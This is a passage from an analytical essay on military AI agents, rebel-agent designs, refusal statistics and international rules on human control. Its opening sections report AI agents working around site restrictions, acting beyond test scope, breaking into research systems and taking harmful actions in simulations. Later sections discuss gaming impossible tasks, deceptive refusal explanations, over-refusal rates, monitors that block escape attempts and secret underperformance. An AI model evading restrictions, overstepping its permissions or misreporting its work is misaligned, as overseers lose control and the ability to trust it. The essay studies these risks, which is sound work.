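Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports milder cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal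 Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, went further in hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its publicly released models were off.

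### What the incidents mean for weapons

The incidents support part of Hamilton's reasoning. When a restriction kept these agents from finishing a task, many of them looked for a way around it without being told to, and some did so after recognizing that they probably lacked permission. They treated the restriction as an obstacle to avoid, as the drone in the thought experiment treated the vetoes.

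These incidents do not show that an armed agent would attack its operators. OpenAI's agents harmed the company by breaking into its research systems and knocking out an internal service, but they were seeking answers and access, not trying to remove a supervisor. In an assessment of other hacking tests, Anthropic found that Claude kept to the exercise it had been given, never hid evidence of its actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The closest parallel to the drone comes from earlier experiments with invented scenarios. Anthropic describes leading models taking harmful actions in simulations involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

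The frequencies can't be applied to weapons either. Hacking tests reward a model for persisting and getting past obstacles, and the companies had turned off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Because the improvement came from those additions, an armed force would have to build and test an equivalent for its own agents.

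Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is much less reassuring for a military agent, whose ordinary use may well include helping with attacks. When Anthropic altered one of its transcripts to make it clearer the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that they were more likely to do real harm. A model that has learned to treat attacking as its task may give too little weight to signs that the target is wrong.

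Impossible tasks are also common in war. A commander may order an agent to plan the destruction of a missile battery in a hospital courtyard without endangering the patients. If there is no way to do this, the useful answer is to say so. An agent that behaves as OpenAI's did might instead lower its estimate of the blast radius until a plan appears to comply. The commander would then receive a plan that looks lawful, with no sign that the agent had failed to find one that is.

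The exchange that ended in "GO" points to a weakness in requiring permission before every strike. The requirement protects people only if the weapon can distinguish a human's permission from a message sent by another machine. In a network where dozens of agents pass instructions to one another, a language model should not decide whether a message counts as permission. Ordinary software or hardware that the agents cannot alter should check for a coded signal instead.

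Some companies are already adding controls of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. On a drone without a radio link, the alert would not reach anyone, but the program could still block the action and end the task.

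### Microsoft's rule that a model should fail

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets out how Microsoft AI's own models should behave. THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft puts human control first. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

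The rule applies well beyond Microsoft's products. It covers actions that a list of penalties would miss, because a drone that destroys the tower and a drone that hides behind a hill are both evading the operator's veto. It is also separate from refusing an order on moral or legal grounds, since an agent may have no objection to an order but find no permitted way to carry it out.

Writing the rule down is easier than training a model to follow it. Suppose a completed task earns 10 points, an honest report of failure earns 0, and evaluators catch one evasion in ten. Evading the rules then earns more on average than reporting failure, unless the penalty for being caught exceeds 90 points. Even a larger penalty may mainly teach the model to avoid the kinds of evasion that evaluators notice. Rewarding honest reports of failure would help, and OpenAI is expanding similar training that rewards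 models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Rewarding an agent too much for failure would teach it to give up whenever a task is hard. Armed forces could test for this along with evasion. Evaluators might give an agent a hundred orders, half of them difficult but achievable and half impossible within the rules, without telling it which are which. They would count how often it reported success on an impossible order and how often it gave up on an achievable one. They would need both counts because an agent that gave up on every order would break no rules but would be useless to a commander.

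## Proposals for machines that refuse orders

Microsoft's draft code deals with a model that can find no permitted way to carry out an order, whereas rebel agents can object to the order itself. Aha and Coman use "rebellion" in *The AI Rebellion* (2017) for everything from mild reluctance to outright refusal. Both worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, whose Tactical Battle Manager has to obey its lead pilot.

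A machine that can refuse orders has much less power than one that can choose its own goals. A drone that refuses to bomb a building prevents one attack, and the commander still decides what it does next. But a refusal at the wrong moment can lead to deaths, so armed forces would need to know how often a machine refuses wrongly and whose rules it applies.

### How a rebel agent would refuse

Aha and Coman divide a machine's refusal of an order into four stages. Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to destroy a warehouse full of ammunition. In the first stage, pre-rebellion, the drone monitors its surroundings for anything relevant to whether it should refuse, and its camera records people carrying stretchers into the warehouse. In the second, deliberation, its software assesses whether this is enough to refuse, perhaps by comparing a score with a threshold. In the third, execution, the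 drone holds fire and tells the commander why. In the last, post-rebellion, it responds to the commander's answer by repeating the objection or dropping it. Commanders would care most about this last stage, because it determines whether the drone can veto an attack or only delay it.

Aha and Coman list a broad range of possible motives for refusal because they had games and teamwork in mind as well as safety. An agent might refuse a task that is unethical or unsafe, or that would overburden its teammates. It might also object to a task that taught it nothing, or side with a human group that it classed as oppressed. Armed forces could hardly accept these last two motives, and a weapon that acted on the last one could end up choosing sides in the war.

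An agent could decide whether to refuse an order by predicting whether refusing would achieve anything, but this is a poor test for a weapon. A drone ordered to bomb a warehouse would comply if it predicted that the commander would otherwise send another aircraft, even though courts do not excuse a soldier on the grounds that someone else would have carried out the order.

According to Aha and Coman, a machine usually refuses an order because it and the human have different information. The drone has seen the stretchers, while the commander may be relying on a photograph from last week. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar human mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing on his Ranger platoon. He authorized his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers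 were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat because "AI computes; it does not judge." But he accepts that a system that flagged contradictions in the sensor data might have changed the outcome, and flagging contradictions is much of what a rebel agent would do.

An armed force could let a drone's evidence stop an attack but never start one, because a strike can't be undone and a commander can usually reverse a refusal. The main exception is defence against something like an incoming missile, when there would be no time to reverse a refusal.

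A refusal is also only as useful as its explanation. Coman and Aha (2018) note in *AI Rebel Agents* that an agent could justify its rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". If developers rewarded a language model whenever commanders accepted its refusals, it would learn to give persuasive reasons, which might not be its real ones. Requiring the drone to send its evidence, such as the picture of the stretchers, would make false explanations easier to catch.

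Rebel agents could also object to what other people are doing. The best-known human example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. He landed between American soldiers and fleeing villagers, and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. The Army later gave him a medal. Thompson went further than refusing an order, because he adopted a goal of his own and was ready to use force against his own side to achieve it. Few people would want to give a machine that power.

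*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, suggested a milder version in which robots would report soldiers' unethical behaviour to their commanders, but noted that this might damage trust within a squad. It also listed "refusing an otherwise-legitimate order" among the risks of military robots, alongside malfunctions and hacking.

### Arkin's ethical governor

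Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a simpler design a decade before Aha and Coman. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It permits the attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule of engagement calls for it. It then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still excessive.

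One of Arkin's simulated tests was based on a real event. In 2006 an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and officers held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack for the same reason.

The governor does not set its own goals. After blocking an attack, it does not look for a better target or decide that the mission should change. This makes it fairly easy to test, since evaluators can give it thousands of proposed attacks and count how many it correctly allows or blocks.

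The governor's drawback is that it considers one attack at a time. Suppose a commander orders a robot aircraft to destroy the five bridges into a besieged town, one after another, to starve the civilians inside. Enemy troops use every bridge, so the governor might approve all five attacks, although starving civilians as a method of warfare is unlawful. A rebel agent that could examine the goal might object to the first attack. But it would need to infer the commander's aim, which probably requires a language model, and its judgements would be harder to test than the governor's.

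Both machines also depend on their sensor data. If the recognition software labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, neither machine has a basis for refusing. Wendell Wallach writes in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Arkin wants to confine autonomous weapons to tightly constrained settings with effective human oversight. The risk of such errors may be his reason.

### The soldier's duty to refuse

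Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders is still responsible unless he was legally bound to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli court, which held that a black flag flies over it. The case concerned border police who in 1956 shot dozens of Arab villagers coming home after a curfew that many of them had not heard about.

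The word "manifestly" sets a high threshold. A private ordered to shell a building does not have to work out whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, because he rarely has the information and an army whose soldiers debated every order could not fight. But he must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, because any soldier can recognize without legal advice that it is unlawful.

A machine could follow the same rule, but unlike a soldier it faces no punishment for deciding wrongly. Soldiers also differ from one another. If a captain orders thirty people to shoot prisoners, one or two may refuse and shame the rest into stopping, whereas thirty copies of the same software will probably all obey or all refuse. As with the underwater vehicle and its pings, an enemy who knew what made the machine refuse could exploit it, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. That would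 be a war crime if it led to deaths or serious injuries, but the law would not deter every enemy.

### Why most refusals could be wrong

Even an accurate machine would refuse mostly lawful orders if unlawful ones were rare. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the machine refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders and 2 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are unlawful and the machine refuses 95 of them. It also refuses 2 percent of the 99,900 lawful orders, which is 1,998. The share of its refusals that are correct is

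95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 percent

The machine blocks 21 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stops. Its designers would have to cut false refusals to about one in 1,050 lawful orders to make even half of its refusals correct.

A machine could refuse fewer lawful orders if it refused only in the plainest cases, as the law expects of soldiers. Suppose it then catches 60 percent of unlawful orders and refuses 1 lawful order in 2,000. Given 100 unlawful orders and 100,000 lawful ones, it would make 60 correct refusals and 50 wrong ones.

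Alternatively, the machine could explain its concern and ask the commander to confirm the order. Suppose commanders, when asked, withdraw 80 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. The table compares the options over 100,000 orders.

| What the machine does | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders blocked | Lawful orders delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 100 | 0 | 0 |
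| Refuses whenever it detects a problem | 5 | 1,998 | 0 |
| Refuses only in the plainest cases | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Asks for confirmation whenever it detects a problem | 24 | 20 | 1,978 |

Outright refusal prevents 19 more unlawful attacks than asking does, but it blocks 1,978 more lawful orders, or about 104 for each extra unlawful attack it prevents. Some of those lawful orders would have protected a town or a trapped patrol. With these numbers, asking is the better default when a delay of a few seconds would do little harm.

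The result depends heavily on how the commander responds. With 21 false alarms for every real one, he may start to confirm out of habit. If he withdrew only 20 percent of the unlawful orders, 81 of the 100 would go ahead. Asking him to confirm also helps only when the order is a mistake. A commander who didn't know about the stretchers will probably cancel the attack, but one who means to kill the wounded will confirm it. The machine could ask a second officer instead, and it could still refuse the most clearly unlawful orders whatever anyone replied.

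Unlawful orders are probably more common in some units than in others. In a unit where 1 order in 20 is unlawful, about 71 percent of the first machine's refusals would be correct. That unit needs the machine most, but its commander is the most likely to disable the refusals.

### Moral reasons and dignity

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two objections to autonomous weapons that they meant to hold however good the technology became. The first is that morality cannot be fully codified. A programmed machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce that judgement to rules, and many philosophers think this is impossible. John McDowell argued that, for any set of moral rules, mechanically applying them will sometimes seem wrong. For example, it could seem wrong to apply a rule against shooting people who raise their hands to a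 man who is holding a detonator in one of his.

*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replied that a machine could learn moral principles from examples without anyone writing them down. Language models have strengthened this reply, because they can respond sensibly to many moral cases that nobody programmed them to handle. That does not prove they exercise moral judgement, but it makes the need for a complete list of rules much less obvious.

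The second objection is that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask us to imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by the harm he does. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and they think an autonomous weapon resembles him. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

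*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. Some kill out of hatred or revenge, which a machine cannot do. The paper argues that a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

The dignity objection holds that people should be killed only by someone who understands what death is and can show mercy. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, as writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.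 They also ask whether the same concerns apply to long-range weapons guided by humans. An artillery crew thirty kilometres away never considers its victims as individuals. The objection is more convincing where a machine replaces a soldier who would have seen the victim's face.

Arkin replies that what happens to civilians matters more than the motives of whoever fires. He compares robots with soldiers as they are, and cites a US Army survey in which some soldiers who had served in Iraq approved of abusing civilians. Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 150 more wrongful attacks than the machine. If real machines achieved anything like this, insisting on good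 motives would be very hard to justify to the victims. But Arkin's case depends on actual error rates, and Danaher's figures are hypothetical.

### Whether the objections apply to refusing or to choosing goals

The objection that ethics cannot be fully written down as rules is weak against machines that only refuse orders. An incomplete set of rules can still stop a machine from shooting prisoners, and when the rules miss a case, the outcome is the same as it would have been without them. The rules do harm when they block lawful orders by mistake, and evaluators can count those mistakes. Choosing goals is different because there is no short list of things to rule out. A machine that decides whether to defend a town or save a convoy has to weigh considerations that nobody listed, and evaluators may not agree on the right answer.

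The objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons hardly applies to refusing orders, since a machine that holds fire needs good motives no more than a rifle's safety catch does. The objection is stronger against machines that choose goals than against machines that choose targets. When a human orders attacks on enemy artillery to protect a town and a machine picks the guns, a person still has a reason for the killing. If the machine also chose the goal, there may be no person who has such a reason. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) defended autonomous weapons partly on the ground that they "inherit their goals from us", but this defence does not work for an agent that derives its own sub-goals.

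The dignity objection applies to a machine whose new goal requires killing people whom no human has considered, but not to a machine that declines to kill or an underwater vehicle that adopts the goal of retreating. Arkin's reply applies both to machines that refuse orders and to machines that choose their own goals. It is easier to support for refusal, because researchers can compare how many wrongful attacks occur with and without a governor. To support it for choosing goals, they would have to estimate how many civilians would have died if a human had chosen a different goal.

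### Whose values a refusing machine carries

A machine's grounds for refusing an order come from whoever wrote its rules or trained it, whereas a soldier's conscience comes from family, religion, training and experience. In Arkin's governor, the grounds are the law of war and the rules of engagement, so the armed forces control much of their content. If a company supplies the machine, some of the grounds may be the company's own, and this possibility became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026.

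Anthropic allowed the US military to use its model Claude but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). They disagreed partly about reliability. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the Pentagon insisted that it must decide what its tools can do safely. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, and within a week the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

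In this case the refusal came from a company, Anthropic, and its contract rather than from a machine, but the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could make its model, Claude, refuse too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the latter was a misunderstanding. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the government lawyer Eric Hamilton said at a court hearing that the worry was that Anthropic would manipulate the software instead of "merely raising concerns and pushing back". If a model secretly does its job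 badly, commanders cannot plan around it as they could an open refusal.

Two courts ruled on two separate designations, and on 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside. According to MeriTalk, she found for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law, though she accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. She called the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of critical software.

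On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a different law with a broader definition. That law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed. Anthropic said that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

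The dispute continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government.

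If the ruling stands, it could discourage companies from building rebel agents for the US military. The judges did not consider such a machine, but a company that trained a model to refuse certain orders without the department's agreement might well fit the majority's definition, even if its motives were good. Promising to refuse only unlawful orders might not help, because the department would regard every mistaken refusal of a lawful order as a breach of "all lawful uses".

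The department could avoid this by writing the grounds for refusal itself and testing each new version of the model against them. Commanders would then know what the machine might refuse, and the values would come from a government that voters can replace. Companies could still decline to sell a model for work they considered unsafe.

This arrangement would protect civilians from a commander who breaks the rules, but it would offer little protection if the government itself changed them. A government that wanted its forces to fire on a peaceful crowd could first delete the rule against doing so from every machine it owned. It cannot reprogram human soldiers this way, and regimes have fallen because troops refused to shoot.

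## Rules on human control and who may set the goal

Governments write the rules for their own machines, within the limits set by the law of war. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class. States have discussed one in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a text that may or may not be binding. Their drafts and national policies deal mostly with who or what selects a target and much less with who sets the goal, even though the goal can determine whether an attack on that target is lawful.

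### One bridge, two objectives

Suppose an army is considering bombing a road bridge in a town and expects the attack to kill twelve civilians in nearby houses. An enemy armoured brigade will cross the bridge tonight to attack a garrison of 800 soldiers. Enemy supply trucks also use the bridge, but they could take another one forty minutes away, which is too weak for tanks. Whether the twelve deaths would be proportionate depends on the military advantage, which depends on what the army is trying to achieve.

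| | Objective A: hold the garrison's position | Objective B: slow the enemy's supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The army's plan | Reinforcements reach the garrison tomorrow | The garrison leaves before the brigade arrives |
| What destroying the bridge achieves | The brigade arrives too late to take the position | The brigade arrives late at an empty position, and the trucks lose forty minutes |
| Expected civilian deaths | 12 | 12 |
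| Likely judgement | Probably proportionate | Excessive |

The bridge, the bomb, the enemy and the civilians are the same in both columns. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, so careful commanders could disagree about objective A. Hardly any, however, would accept twelve deaths for a forty-minute delay. A machine that chooses the objective therefore determines the military gain against which civilian deaths are weighed, even if a human estimates those deaths perfectly.

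The choice of objective also affects whether the bridge is a lawful target. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says a bridge is a military objective only in particular circumstances, such as when enemy forces are about to cross it. Destroying the bridge must offer a definite military advantage at the time, and under objective B it might not.

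Armies have many legitimate goals of very different importance, and a machine that picks among them influences how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. But it can't make an attack lawful just by adopting a more ambitious goal. The ICRC points out that the military advantage has to be substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. Some goals, such as frightening the population, bring no military advantage in the legal sense.

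The danger is greater if the software measures advantage as progress towards its current goal. Bombing the bridge might be the most useful strike for either goal, so a machine that ranks strikes by usefulness would put it first both times. No one could tell from the ranking that only one of the goals was worth twelve lives.

Goals also affect which strikes are assessed together. The United States, Britain and several other countries hold that the military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". Suppose an enemy has six radars with overlapping coverage, and destroying each one would probably kill two civilians. Destroying only one radar leaves no gap, so the two deaths would be excessive. Destroying all six opens a corridor for aircraft, which might justify twelve deaths. An agent that sets the goal of opening a corridor changes the legal assessment of each strike, because the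 six are then judged as one attack.

The ICRC accepts a similar example, in which weapons attack radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. But it insists that the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. An agent ordered to maintain air superiority over sector 7 therefore could not justify a strike as a contribution to that order, because the order has no end point.

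### Roff's strategic robot problem

Heather Roff made a broader argument about objectives in 2014, when most of the debate was about whether machines could tell soldiers from civilians. Roff looked at the earlier step of deciding what to attack. In American doctrine, this process starts with the commander's objectives. The staff then works out which enemy capabilities stand in the way, which objects to attack to weaken those capabilities, and what to use in the attack. The commander approves the result, forces carry it out, and the staff assesses the effects and starts again.

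Roff worried that a machine able to draw up such a list would take over part of the commander's job and make the humans in the command structure redundant. This strategic robot problem would remain even if the machine never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

For example, a commander might order a machine to weaken the enemy's air defences. The machine could list as targets the radars, the power station that supplies them or the barracks where their crews sleep. Attacking any of these would serve the order, but the power station also supplies a city, and attacking the barracks might lead the enemy to bomb barracks in return. The choice of target therefore helps determine what kind of war the two sides will fight.

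The usual reply is that humans can fix the objective in advance. In 2013 Michael Schmitt suggested a similar approach to proportionality, in which people could program a weapon with the maximum civilian harm it may cause when attacking a given type of target, and adjust the figure as the battle changed. The chair of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether people can exercise control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target" (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

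This reply works if the commander orders attacks on radars only, because the machine then has no strategic decisions to make. It also works for a machine that switches between a few goals, as long as the commander has considered each one. It is much weaker for an agent that derives its own sub-goals, because a commander who sets the objective of weakening air defences has not decided whether to attack the power station. She could set the sub-goals too, but then the agent would do little of the work she wanted it to do.

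A compromise would be to set a limit on civilian harm for each goal instead of each type of target. For the bridge, the commander might accept up to fifteen deaths to hold the garrison's position, but none to slow supplies. If the agent created a new goal, the limit for that goal would be zero until a person changed it. The limits would also need to expire. If the garrison withdrew at nine o'clock, the reason for accepting fifteen deaths would be gone, but a machine that still had the old limit could bomb the bridge at ten.

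### What the expert group agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The central standard in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the draft treats as necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. Davidovic argues that some language-model agents cannot meet this standard.

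The draft lists several measures for achieving this. A human should assess the legal obligations, and those responsible should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. The measure most relevant to goals is that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention".

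The draft does not define "mission parameters". If the term covers only the area, the duration and the types of targets, a wingman could abandon its pilot to chase another enemy aircraft in the same area without changing any of them. If it also covers the purpose of the mission, the wingman would need permission. The word "significantly" is also unclear. An underwater vehicle that retreats from a hostile boat and returns an hour later has arguably made no significant change, but one that stays away for a month has effectively cancelled its survey.

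Under the broad reading, this would be the strongest rule on machine-set goals in any text considered here. But the draft had no legal force and said only that states "should" follow the rule.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a later meeting, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the report a "monumental result", according to a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires human judgement and control and includes measures specifying how people exercise them. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

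The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats were responsible for most of this. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (2026) says they revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours of the talks. They removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) adds that they also cut the requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for considering ethics. Each country brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

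Losing the review of targets also affects human control over goals, because a person who examines a proposed target can ask what the attack is for. None of these three press reports mentions the clause on mission parameters, so it is unclear from them whether the clause was kept.

States also disagree about what the remaining words require. Greece said during the talks that it preferred the initial wording on human control (United Nations). Turkey recorded its view that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" (United Nations). Turkey's reading is reasonable for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where the goal never changes, but it leaves open whether anyone has to approve the change when a weapon can change its goal.

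### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants much stricter rules. Its position paper, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, starts from the premise that only humans can decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they have to decide this before activating it, so the commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active.

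The ICRC developed this requirement for targets, but it also has strong implications for goals. In a small area free of civilians, a commander can meet it for a weapon with three possible goals and four types of target by checking all twelve combinations. She couldn't list the goals of an armed agent that derived its own sub-goals, so using it would be unlawful unless something else limited its possible attacks tightly enough for her to assess them all.

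Another of the organization's proposals could provide such a limit. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike the bridge, an enemy tank is normally a lawful target whether the army wants to hold a position or slow supplies. Proportionality would still depend on the goal, but the machine's choice of goal would no longer affect what it was allowed to attack. The proposal would also have ruled out the attack on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

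The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August before the September deletions, objected that the draft report contained no such ban and had dropped an earlier restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. It still urged states to keep the rest of the draft as a basis for a treaty.

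The position paper does not cover software that helps people make decisions. It therefore excludes an agent that formulates a goal, proposes a target and leaves the firing to a pilot, although such an agent may influence the course of the war more than a drone that picks one tank out of ten.

### American, Chinese and British texts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) is the American policy that comes closest to addressing goals. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Testing must also establish that a weapon completes its engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

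The rule on intentions is useful because it covers more than the choice of target. A weapon that destroyed both a lawful target and the bridge it was on would break the rule if the commander needed the bridge. But the rule applies to individual engagements, so a machine could keep every attack consistent with someone's intentions and still pursue a series of attacks that nobody planned. The directive also groups commanders and operators together and does not specify what the weapon should do if their intentions conflict. For example, an operator might want to hit the convoy on the bridge while the commander wants the bridge intact.

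The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It bans no level of delegation, so they could approve a weapon that derives its own goals. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the Navy could let its underwater survey vehicle formulate any goal without such a review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for a yearly review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department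 would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the government had not published a new version by late that month, according to Tan.

A requirement to respect the chain of command could be useful if the new directive applies it to goals. The agent in charge of sector 7 would then have to leave senior commanders to decide, for example, whether to bomb a neutral country's airfield. But a machine can also respect the chain of command in a much weaker sense, by accepting orders from the right people with no limits on how it interprets them.

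China proposed a very different test in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It listed five basic characteristics of the weapons that states should discuss: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and evolve, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons.

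Almost nothing that armed forces want to build would meet all five of these conditions, because a weapon with an off switch fails one of them. Evolution is also different from setting goals. A language-model agent can derive a new sub-goal from an order without learning anything permanently, and a weapon could learn to recognize tanks better without changing its goal. China's evolution condition would cover a machine that learned during a war to pursue new kinds of goals, but only if it also met the other four.

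Of these texts, only the British definition of 2017 made goals central. Under it, an autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent, so the quadcopters near Bakhmut would not qualify, but an agent that worked out what air superiority required would. The definition sensibly distinguished choosing a target from interpreting a purpose, but it let Britain promise not to build autonomous weapons while remaining free to build weapons that choose whom to kill. The government's 2022 policy instead calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and this requirement does not mention intent.

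The next table applies each text to armed machines at the four levels of delegation. Several entries are interpretations, because most drafters were not thinking about goals.

| Text | 1. Choosing a target | 2. Switching goals | 3. Deriving sub-goals | 4. Setting objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations draft, December 2025 | Permitted within limits | Unclear | Needs a human on the broad reading of "mission parameters" | Needs a human on the broad reading |
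| ICRC position, 2026 | Permitted only against objects that are military by nature, with other limits | Permitted if the commander can assess every possible strike | Ruled out in most cases | Ruled out |
| US directive, 2023 | Permitted after review | Permitted if consistent with human intentions | Permitted on the same condition, which is hard to test | Not addressed |
| China's paper, 2018 | Permitted unless all five characteristics apply | Same | Same; new goals alone do not count as evolution | Not addressed |
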